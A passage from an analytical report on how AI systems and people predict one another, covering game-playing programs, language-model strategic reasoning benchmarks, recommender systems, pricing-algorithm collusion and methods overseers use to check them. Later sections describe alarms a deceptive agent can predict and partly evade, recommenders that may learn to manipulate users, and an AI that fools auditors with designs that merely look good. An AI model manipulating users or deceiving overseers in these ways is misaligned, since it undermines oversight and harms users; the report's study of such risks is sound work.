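The chess results come close to the test proposed at the start of the report, which compares a program trained on human games with one trained through self-play. Monroe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. The resulting network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish, generally considered the strongest engine, in several online tournaments. Both networks learned by predicting recorded moves, so the main difference is whether people or a program made those moves. But Leela's network is over twice as large and doesn't take players' ratings into account. The comparison also requires knowing how often Leela's network predicts human moves, which Monroe and colleagues didn't report.

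In Diplomacy, the best comparison is between BRBot and DORA. They had the same kind of network, largely the same training procedure and the same aim of scoring as much as possible. The main difference was that BRBot trained among imitations of people and DORA among copies of itself. BRBot scored 10 points more than DORA in the tournament, about twice the standard error of the difference, and 5 points more in the larger test among programs. Diplodocus did even better, but its result is harder to interpret because its penalty for departing from human play arguably makes its goal more complex. BRBot had no such penalty on its own moves, so a program doesn't need a more complex goal to benefit from human data.

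Compute explains little of this. DORA's self-play used a lot of compute (the two-player version took 192 graphics processors about a week), and more self-play moved the program further from human play. In Overcooked, too, how well programs with the same reward played with people depended on their training partners.

The social training explanation also predicts that a program trained on human games will lose much of its advantage among players unlike those in the games. As predicted, the hybrid scored 36.3% among programs that play like people and 3.2% among DORAs.

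## Tests of language models and of the people who face them

A language model learns to predict the next word in huge collections of text, most of it written by people, so it gets far more social training than any chess or poker program. It also takes far more compute to train. We can't tell from a high score in a game which of these helped. We can learn a little more by comparing models of different sizes, or the same model before and after extra training.

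### Why many games can't reveal depth

Level-k theory suggests testing a model by having it play a game and working out its level from its move. But people have written about the two-thirds game and similar games for decades, so a model may just repeat a good answer from its training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites two studies that suggest this happens. In one, models did much worse on random tables of payoffs than on well-known games. In the other, models kept playing the usual strategy after the researchers changed the payoffs in a way that changed the equilibrium.

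Another flaw in many games is that players at different levels make the same move. Suppose two players each demand some of 10 coins, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. A level-0 player demands 7. A level-1 player expects this and demands the other 3. A level-2 player expects a demand for 3, and so demands 7. Nobody can tell from a demand for 7 whether the player reasoned two steps ahead or not at all.

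Zhang and Sarkar therefore used four games in which each level up to at least 9 leads to a different move. In the first, two players each request 50 to 70 points and receive the number they request. A player who requests exactly 2 fewer than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly 1 fewer gets a bonus of 8. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68, level 2 requests 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

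A model could do well in this game by subtracting 2 each time, without reasoning about the other players. To prevent that, Zhang and Sarkar designed a game with an irregular pattern. Five players sit in a ring, and each requests and receives 1 to 20 points. A player gets 10 extra for requesting exactly 3 fewer than the neighbour on the left, or 3 extra for requesting exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. The requests from level 0 up are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. They jump from 11 to 18 because, when both neighbours request 11, requesting 8 earns 18 points and requesting 18 earns 21.

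The other two games are an auction in which the loser also pays, and a game of dividing 20 points.

### Depth when stated and when inferred

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The right answer was always one level above the opponent. In some trials the prompt described the opponent's level, while in others the model received only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random errors. The table gives the range across the four models against the opponents that made the fewest errors.

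| Game | Correct when level was stated | Correct when level was inferred | Within one level when inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting 50 to 70 points | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| Ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Dividing 20 points | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |

The models handled stated levels well, and all four came within one level of the right answer in over 80% of trials in every game. Sonnet scored lowest in each row because it usually stopped one step short when the answer required more than four steps. Its individual steps were mostly correct best responses, so it had miscounted the steps rather than misjudged the opponent's incentives.

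Accuracy fell sharply in three of the games when the models had to infer the level, and Zhang and Sarkar conclude that learning from an opponent's past play is much harder for the models. But some of the drop may come from the scoring, which counts only the best reply to the opponent's intended move as correct. An opponent that makes errors often makes a different move, and the best reply to its actual play can be different.

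The game of dividing 20 points shows how large this effect can be. If the two demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other player gets nothing. A level-1 opponent expects a demand for 20, so its best move is 19. In Zhang and Sarkar's set-up, the chance of each move is proportional to exp(10 × r), where r runs from 0 for the opponent's worst move to 1 for its best. This opponent therefore demands 19 about 41% of the time, 18 about 24% of the time, and lower numbers less often. The test's correct answer is 18, which earns an average of 5.9 points against this opponent, while demanding 15 earns 10.5.

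The same thing happens at one point in the first game. A level-9 opponent intends to request 52 but does so only about 76% of the time. The answer counted as correct, 50, then earns about 68.3 points on average, while requesting 70 guarantees 70 and is therefore the better reply. The models requested 70 in 64 of 80 such trials. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as falling back to level 0, even though the models' written reasoning had identified the opponent almost exactly.

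So the low scores in the bottom half of the table are weak evidence that the models misread their opponents. Asking each model to predict its opponent's next move would have tested this more directly.

The models did better when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected *them* to do. Sonnet did this in 6% of the trials with inferred levels, and was correct in 40% of those and 19% of the rest. DeepSeek did it in 66% of trials, and was correct in 21% of those and 10% of the rest. This could mean that thinking about the opponent's expectations helps, or that models do it more often in the easier trials.

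### Model size and adaptation

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether larger models reason further, on six sizes of one older family, Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Using one family avoids most differences in training data and method, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of compute than comparing different companies' models does.

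In the two-thirds game, larger models mostly chose lower numbers, as they would if they were reasoning further. But the largest chose 44.4 at every setting, which is higher than the average of 36.7 among Nagel's players. Since 44.4 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the model may have stopped after two steps of elimination. The 3-billion-parameter model chose about 0.9 on average when its parameters were stored with 4 bits each and about 44.5 with 8 bits, so these choices aren't a very reliable measure of how far a model reasons.

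Teo's second game lasted ten rounds. In each round, four players had 20 tokens each and could put any number into a shared pot, which paid every player 0.4 for each token in it. A player who contributed a token had a net loss of 0.6, but the group received 1.6 in total. People began by contributing about half their tokens and gave about 0.9 fewer each round after that. Average contributions by models of every size rose slightly over the game. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a fixed level for each type of game and doesn't update its beliefs as it plays.

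That conclusion may be too strong. Every group consisted of copies of one model, which may have given each other nothing to react to. Human groups often include someone who contributes little, and the others react to that person. When Teo told the models what the other players had contributed on average, the largest model gave 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for every extra token from the others, much like cooperative people, while smaller models responded less.

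The models also failed to look ahead. The largest model almost always contributed its usual amount in the last round, when there is no future cooperation left to protect, even if the prompt pointed out that it was the last. But Teo cites another study in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round, so the failure may be limited to small models.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CHBench*, estimated levels for six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had the models play 15 two-player games for 30 rounds each, then found the mix of levels that best explained each model's choices. They preferred this to judging models by their points because a good predictor can earn less than a bad one. In one of their examples, a player who perfectly predicts a random opponent and best-responds gets 0.5 points, while the opponent gets 3.

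The average level was between 0.4 and 1.2, depending on the model and the estimation method. It rose to between 1.0 and 1.5 when the models could see the results of earlier rounds. The models that started at low levels improved most, and GPT-4o barely changed. Discussing the game with another copy of the same model lowered the level of every model except DeepSeek's.

These levels look a little lower than people's, which are often estimated to average about 1.5. But the models had to answer with a single number, without writing out any reasoning first. Zhang and Sarkar cite a study of other guessing games in which models trained to reason reached about three steps, compared with fewer than two for people.

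### Poker against an opponent that doesn't adapt

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the researchers adjusted the results for luck. All 14 lost. The table gives some of the losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit used earlier for Libratus.

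| Player | Loss per hand (± one standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | 160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | 182 ± 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4 | 600 ± 151 |
| A player who folds whenever possible | 646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 ± 256 |
| A player who chooses at random | 2,849 ± 300 |

GPT-5.3's best result is close to the 147 that professionals lost to Libratus, though the opponents were different programs. The first two rows show the same model with more and less time to reason. The version with more time cost 3.6 times as much, and the improvement was smaller than the margin of error.

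These losses are weak evidence of how well the models read an opponent. A model has little to gain by studying the habits of a near-equilibrium program, and this program doesn't adjust its play to exploit the models' habits.

The models seem to have such habits. After an opening raise, for example, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with nearly all the others it played, so a watchful opponent would know that another raise meant a very strong hand. Provost and colleagues found that the models generally looked for the best move with the cards they held, without considering all the hands each player might have. Some errors had nothing to do with the opponent, such as when GPT-5.3 misremembered whether its two cards were of the same suit, which happened in about 2% of hands.

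When language models play each other, reading an opponent can help a model win. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* ranks 17 models on 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, with GPT-5.2 first. Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle, launched a two-player poker tournament between models in February 2026. But a model could top either ranking by exploiting its opponents or just by making fewer mistakes than they do.

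### Werewolf and what a ranking can show

Game Arena also ranks models at Werewolf, where success depends much more on other players' beliefs. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who their partners are. The others, the villagers, have to identify them through discussion and votes. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. These models could detect, for example, when a player's public claims didn't match their votes.

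*The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) tested language models on Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. In each of 386 games, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February), which corresponds to winning about 92% of the games between them.

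One of GPT-6 Astra's wins shows the kind of reasoning that helps players win this game. The evil team's leader, the Demon, pretended to be the Investigator, a good player who receives clues about who is evil. An evil teammate then suggested that the Demon accuse him, since he was expendable. The good team executed the teammate, and one of its members used a special power to confirm that he had been evil. The Demon now looked like an honest Investigator and became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

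For this plan to work, the evil team had to foresee that the good team might learn the truth about the dead player, and what wrong conclusion that team would draw about the Demon. This looks like reasoning about other players' beliefs, but it is only one game, which Patel chose because it was impressive.

The rankings are harder to interpret. A win may depend on lying well, remembering a long conversation, coordinating with teammates or understanding the rules, and the final score doesn't separate these skills from predicting other players.

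A rating also depends on who else is in the pool. Suppose one program always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, so that all three are equally good. If nine more scissors players join, the rock player ranks first without having changed. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* finds that redundant data can similarly bias Elo ratings, the system used in chess, when they rank language models on prompts from users. Playing more matches doesn't solve this. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes over a hundred matches between every pair of models for Game Arena's chess ranking, which reduces the effect of luck but leaves the pool the same.

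No people played in Patel's games, and Game Arena's rankings also come from models playing each other. As with DORA in Diplomacy, the model that plays Werewolf best against other models may not be the best at reading people.

Researchers could measure prediction directly by pausing a Werewolf game each day and asking each villager for the probability that each other player is a werewolf. Each werewolf would then guess those probabilities. This would show how well each side models the other, regardless of who wins.

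### Training on social games

Extra training tests social experience better than a ranking does. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games in which players talk, cooperate with teammates and work out hidden roles. The model learned first from examples and then by trial and error, with the result of each game as its reward. It played against Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model with nearly seven times as many parameters.

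| Qwen3-4B's win rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The three games it trained on | 33% | 81% |
| Three other social games | 39% | 54% |

Changing the prompt instead of training the model raised its win rate by only about 6 percentage points. Training also helped models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

A small model with the right experience can evidently beat a much larger one at these games. But it gained 48 points in the games it had practised and only 15 in the others, so most of what it learned was probably specific to those games. The part that carried over could be a better understanding of other players, or something simpler, such as keeping track of a long game. Beating Gemma also doesn't show that the model got better at predicting people.

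### How well models predict people

Since language models learn from human text, we might expect them to predict human choices well. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, using a large set of people's decisions between gambles. They asked models including GPT-4o both to choose as a person would and to predict what people chose.

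The models' answers were too close to expected value theory, under which the best option is the one with the highest total after each prize is multiplied by its probability. For example, an 80% chance of $40 has an expected value of $32, so it is better under the theory than a certain $30, but many people would take the $30.

Liu, Geng and colleagues also compared how models and people interpret someone else's choices, for example by inferring that person's preferences from a decision. The models' interpretations closely matched people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so the models seem to have learned how people explain behaviour better than how people behave. This makes sense because the models are trained on text, which contains many explanations of why someone did something and relatively few complete records of people's choices.

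Results from the two-thirds game are similar. In a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues that Teo describes, recent models guessed about 18 on average, while people guessed about 37. A model that correctly expected people to average 37 would do well to guess about 25, so only the gap between 25 and 18 needs explaining. To find out what a model expects, researchers have to ask it for a forecast.

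Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of models share human biases, using experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal these biases in people. On questions about preferences, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer. Telling a model to be rational reduced its biases. The experiments recorded the models' own answers rather than their predictions of people's answers, so a model that reasons correctly about probabilities might still know exactly which mistakes people make.

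Predicting a group is also difficult because people vary. Teo found that one model's repeated answers in the two-thirds game clustered around one or two numbers, while people's were spread over several levels. Increasing the randomness of the model's output widened the cluster but didn't reproduce the mix of levels. Combining models with different sizes and settings came closer, with a relative spread of 0.18, compared with 0.20 for people and 0.11 for a single set-up. Anyone predicting a crowd's average, as players of the two-thirds game do, has to get this mix roughly right.

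Training on the right records can help a lot, as Maia-3's advantage over the far larger GPT-3.5 at predicting human chess moves shows.

### How well people predict models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude, without seeing results in between.

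The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, 18 lower on average. The share who chose 0 rose from 4% against people to 15% against the models, and students who had done well on other tests of strategic reasoning were especially likely to choose it. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate by all choosing 0 and sharing the prize.

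Practice may explain some of the difference, since everyone played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was also the first task. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

Both models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, chose 50, so the students who expected perfect reasoning had badly overestimated them. ChatGPT justified its answer by mentioning the centipede game, which is unrelated. Both models were already old when the students played in April 2024.

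Their mistake didn't reduce their winnings, because any number below 50 beats two players who both choose 50. A student who chose 0 made the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. One who chose 29 almost hit a target of 28.7. Both won the full £3, so we can't tell from their winnings which of them had the better model of the opponents.

The same choices would have mattered against newer models. Recent models in Alekseenko and colleagues' study guessed 18 on average. If both models had guessed 18, a student would have needed a number below 18 to win. The average student's 23 would have lost, and the students who chose 0 would have won despite being wrong about the models. People's expectations of "AI" can become nearly right when a new version replaces one they were wrong about.

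People also have trouble predicting when a model's answers will be correct. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes a 2024 study in which Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues examined how people generalise from one answer to another. If a friend can solve a hard equation, we can safely assume that the friend can add. People reason the same way about language models, but this works less well because a model's strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern.

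The participants were worse at generalising about language models than about people. They changed their minds more after a model's wrong answers than after its right ones, and tended to think that its performance on simple questions was a poor guide to its performance on harder ones. When people gave a lot of weight to wrong answers, simpler models did better than very large ones such as GPT-4. Rambachan's explanation is that an improved model can give people too much confidence in how it will do on related questions. A more capable model can therefore be harder to use safely if people can't tell where it will fail.

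### The two directions side by side

| Who is predicting | What they predict | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | People's choices between gambles | They expect choices that are too rational |
| Students | Two models' numbers in the two-thirds game | Many expected far more reasoning than the models showed |
| People | Whether a model's next answer will be right | They expect the model's abilities to follow a human pattern |

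In the first two errors, each side overestimated the other's rationality, but the causes may differ. The models that Liu, Geng and colleagues tested had access to huge amounts of human writing and still learned a mistaken view of how people choose. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students probably had little experience of how these models play games and had to guess from their reputation.

None of these studies measured both directions on one task, so we can't tell from them which side predicts the other better. An error in choosing between gambles can't be measured on the same scale as an error in the two-thirds game, and the studies also used different models. Researchers could fairly easily extend Barak and Costa-Gomes's design to measure both directions. Before each round, the student would forecast the models' numbers and the models would forecast the student's, and each would be paid or scored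 for accuracy. The researchers could then give some students a record of the models' past choices, and some models a record of past students' choices. If lack of experience limits each side, both sets of forecasts should improve. Repeating the test with larger and smaller models from one family would show how much extra compute helps.

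## Narrow optimizers in use and the people who oversee them

People probably encounter recommendation systems and pricing programs more often than any other narrow optimizers. A recommendation system picks posts or videos that keep people using an app, and a pricing program sets prices to bring in profit. The companies that run these programs choose the objective, control the software and can measure the results, so they should be able to predict what their programs will do much better than a Go player facing KataGo for the first time can predict its moves.

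### Predicting users and learning what works

One shopkeeper knows that a certain customer buys bread on Fridays and likes jam. Another knows only that jam sells better next to the bread. Both can sell more jam, but only the first has much idea what that customer would do in a different shop.

Large social media platforms mostly work like the first shopkeeper. After Twitter released part of its code in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained its method in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each user and tweet, the system estimates the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking or replying. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and ranks the tweets by their totals.

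Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. (Twitter's real weights were different.) A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.65, so it goes higher in the feed. The system explicitly models what the user will do next, but it doesn't need to represent why.

The pricing programs in most simulations are closer to the second shopkeeper. They are usually Q-learners, like some of the players that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries steered. Such a program doesn't represent its customers or rivals as wanting anything, but it models them implicitly, because its estimate of each price's value reflects how they have responded to that price.

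Even a system that only learns which outputs work can influence people without their noticing. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes an experiment in which 585 people used a simulated Reddit feed. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40%, yet people rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. A program could discover the effect of position by counting clicks, with no information about any individual.

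If a man watches twice as many cooking videos in June as in May, the recommendation system may have learned that he likes cooking, his tastes may have changed, or the system may have influenced him to behave in a way that raises its score. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these explanations are difficult to tell apart, and adds that a system can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable.

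According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), a company that keeps retraining its system and adjusting it to improve short-term results may end up selecting for one that manipulates users over the long term, even if the system doesn't plan far ahead.

### A sleep campaign that increased night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. The app's recommender system predicts how long a user will watch each video and how likely they are to like or share it, then ranks videos by these predictions. In 2022 the company had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For about a week, the system added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of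 users. The bonus ended once a user had received one reminder, so it affected at most one video of the roughly 400 an average user gets each day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. Only 18.5% of the bonus group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, the people who received one because of the bonus increased their night use by about 93%. People who never opened the app at night showed no change. Time spent on live streams, which the bonus didn't affect, also stayed the same. Eight weeks after the campaign, night use was still 3.6% higher.

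Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little data that could correct the error. The reminders supplied that data, and the system changed its recommendations. Over the next eight weeks, the feeds contained about 4% more videos about games and about 2% fewer about books. The categories that gained most tended to be those that fans of celebrity videos already saw often.

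The lasting change in the feeds is good evidence that the system had learned something, although the researchers inferred this from its recommendations. Other results fit their explanation less well. The share of celebrity videos themselves rose by only 0.6% after the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind. This could mean the system had become better at choosing videos within each category, or that some users had got into the habit of staying up.

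The company knew the objective and had set the weights in the scoring rule and the size of the bonus. It designed the campaign to reduce late-night use, but the campaign increased it. Anyone could have guessed from the objective that the system would use new information to increase engagement, but not that a celebrity saying goodnight would provide such useful information.

### Engagement ranking on Twitter and X

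Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested what people can predict from an engagement objective. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

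The tweets the system chose were 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers liked the system's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the most recent ones, by 0.18.

The researchers had published five predictions in advance, based on the objective and on earlier studies of what people share. Four held up. They had also expected the system's choices to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since platforms test their feeds partly on whether people come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Knowing the objective still helped the researchers predict the kind of content the system would favour.

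Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by what they had said they wanted to see. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Changing the objective might therefore have reduced one problem and created another. Each person had only about twenty tweets to re-rank, so this is weak evidence about how a full platform would behave.

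In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. In summer 2023, after Twitter had become X, they randomly assigned 4,965 users to the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't change.

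People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one didn't move back. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after turning the ranking off. However, people who originally chose the chronological feed may differ from other users in unmeasured ways.

Nobody could deduce a shift to the right from an instruction to increase engagement. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that Elon Musk's choices as X's owner may also have played a part. But they cite an earlier study that found Twitter's feed already favoured right-wing content when ranking began in 2016, well before Musk bought the company.

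### Pricing programs in simulation

Suppose two petrol stations are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each earns €1,000 a day if both charge a high price and €600 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns €1,400 and the other earns €300.

If one station responds to a rival's price cut by charging the low price for three days before returning to the high price, the rival gains €400 on the first day and loses at least €400 on each of the next three. The threat of this punishment can therefore keep both prices high, at drivers' expense.

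In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a standard simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. This also happened when the researchers varied the sellers' costs, the demand for their products and the number of sellers.

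The programmers knew each program's exact objective, which was to earn as much as it could. They didn't have to tell the programs to punish each other. A program also didn't need an explicit theory of its rival's motives, because its estimates of what each price would earn already reflected the rival's likely response.

How often this happens outside simulations is less clear. The programs learn slowly, though *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that more advanced ones sometimes learn to collude much faster. It also explains that they can't learn this while their rivals are still trying out prices at random, because a random rival never punishes a price cut, so there is no reason to keep prices high.

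*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes research in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to a market. Like DORA's strategy in Diplomacy, theirs seems to have depended on particular partners. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

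Two programs with the same objective can also behave very differently because they learn differently. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work on programs that update their estimates only for prices they have charged. These programs can keep prices close to what a monopolist would charge, whereas programs that also calculate what other prices would have earned end up charging competitive prices. A likely reason is that a program of the first kind stops charging low prices after a few bad results, so its estimates for them stay low even when those prices would now do well. The video app had a similar problem when it stopped showing some users celebrity videos.

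An overseer who knows the learning method can sometimes rule out collusion. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) proves that certain pricing algorithms will never learn to collude.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there was no public record of which stations adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for stations whose pricing had suddenly changed, using measures such as how often and by how much a station changed its prices and how quickly it responded to its rivals.

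A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy the software when it already expects higher profits. The researchers got around this by using whether a station's brand had adopted the software at its headquarters. This affects the station's chance of adopting but should have less to do with local conditions. In a 2020 draft, Assad and the other economists gave these estimates:

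| Local market | Stations that adopted | Change in profit margin |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No increase |
| More than one station | The station measured | +9% |
| Two stations | One | No change |
| Two stations | Both | +28% |

For a station that made 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would be about 2 cents.

Margins didn't rise at stations without competitors. They should have if the software worked mainly by predicting drivers better, so the increase at competing stations probably came from how their programs responded to each other. A station owner who adopted the software first would have seen no change in margins, and so would have had no warning of what would happen when the station across the road adopted it too.

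This is still indirect evidence. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rates it as "weak positive" and notes that nobody knows to what extent the stations used the same program. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from other markets. In one study, faster pricing technology raised all sellers' prices even when only some sellers had it, and another study found signs of collusion on Amazon. The paper also notes that most simulations involve only two firms, both running the same program, while experiments with people suggest that larger groups find it harder to collude.

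### What an overseer can learn from the objective

An overseer, such as an operator, auditor or regulator, who knows a system's objective can predict what kinds of choices it will favour. A system that ranks posts for engagement should favour those that provoke a reaction, and a pricing program built to maximise profit should move towards prices that earn more. If the system is competent, the overseer can also expect engagement or profit to rise.

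The particular actions are much harder to foresee. According to *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), the influence that programs that learn by trial and error have on users depends on the reward their designers chose, but people's preferences are so complicated that the form of that influence can be impossible to predict. Bellot and colleagues' theorems lead to a similar conclusion about agents in new situations.

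The objective is also a poor guide to a system's mistakes. People could not tell from the video app's objective which videos it was neglecting, or from the aim of winning at Go that KataGo would have trouble with rings. An objective also describes only one program, and the increase in German petrol margins seems to have required two.

Publishing the objective still helps. Narayanan considers Twitter's scoring formula the most important part of its release. The formula gives a large weight to negative feedback, so users can improve their feeds by marking posts they don't want. But readers can easily infer too much from the formula, because a tweet's reach also depends on how users react and how the system responds to those reactions. For example, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but this doesn't mean that two to four times as many people saw them.

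Even experts seem to have disagreed about what the formula rewarded. Milli and colleagues list lingering on a tweet for two minutes among the actions Twitter predicted, while Narayanan concluded that Twitter didn't count this kind of passive behaviour.

### Checks, limits, alarms and inspection

Overseers can't predict everything a system will do, so they need methods that depend less on prediction, such as checking outcomes. In the sleep experiment, the company left a random group of users alone and compared them with the others, which detected an effect without anyone having to foresee it.

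However, the check has to cover the right outcome. If the company had counted only how many people watched the reminders, the campaign would have looked like a success. A regulator who studied a German petrol station before its rival adopted the software would have found nothing wrong.

Outcome checks also find harm only after it has begun, and the experiment on X suggests that turning the system off may not reverse it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes an earlier check. Designers train a model of users on past data and use it to simulate how a new recommendation system would change users' preferences. They can then penalise changes outside a safe range, which could be based on how preferences would change without the system. The method worked in simulated experiments, but a model trained on past behaviour may fail when the new system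 is very different from the old ones.

Even if a system predicts people better than they predict it, an overseer can still check outcomes that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the number of minutes someone spends on an app at 3 a.m. Satisfaction surveys are less reliable, because the system may have influenced the opinions people report.

Limits on a system's actions work even if the overseer can't predict as well as the system does. Suppose a station normally earns 10 cents a litre and the owner caps the program's margin at 12 cents. Customers who together buy 1,000 litres a day will pay at most €20 a day more than usual, whatever the program has learned about them. Minimax play protects a player in the same way.

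This protection gives the owner less flexibility when costs rise. Limits are also harder to choose when a system has billions of possible actions and nobody can list the harmful ones. Each sleep reminder was harmless on its own, and each user in the experiment received at most one boosted reminder. A company could stop all recommendations between 1 and 5 a.m., but people who work at night would lose them too.

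To detect unexpected behaviour, an alarm needs some definition of what is normal. Calvano and colleagues detected collusion by forcing one program to cut its price and watching the others retaliate. But *Learning to Charge More* shows that programs can settle on high prices without any punishment, so an alarm that looks for retaliation would miss them. The paper mentions a broader alternative, in which a regulator statistically audits the data a pricing program collects to check whether the program is plausibly not colluding.

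Alarms become less reliable when the system can predict them. In Alon and colleagues' experiments, for example, the alarm reduced what a deceptive agent could take but didn't stop the deception.

The fourth method, inspecting a system's internals, has become easier in some cases. In January 2026 X released the code for its new feed, and Elon Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. But Narayanan's analysis of the 2023 release shows that outsiders may learn little from code. The rules for ranking a particular tweet were in models trained on users' data, which Twitter couldn't release without violating their privacy. Training data usually affects a model's behavior more than the learning method does.

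A regulator with access to the trained models could learn more by running them on test cases. Even then, some flaws may remain hidden. Anyone could download and study KataGo's network, but its weakness became known when Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against it.

Inspection can still work on a system that predicts people very well if overseers examine its internals directly, rather than relying on its explanations, and understand what they find. For now, firm limits and objective measurements look safer, because overseers can use both without understanding how the system works.

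### Systems that do not model people

Another option is to avoid building systems that predict people. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which is mainly about future systems with abilities as general as a person's. They use "human models" to mean models of what people want or approve of, and of how people think and behave.

Their main argument is that an audit is less reliable when the AI understands the auditors' judgement. In their example, engineers ask an AI to design a transport network for a new city, then examine the proposal and find that it looks good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people's judgement, the design probably is good. If it also knows what impresses engineers, it may have produced a bad design that looks good.

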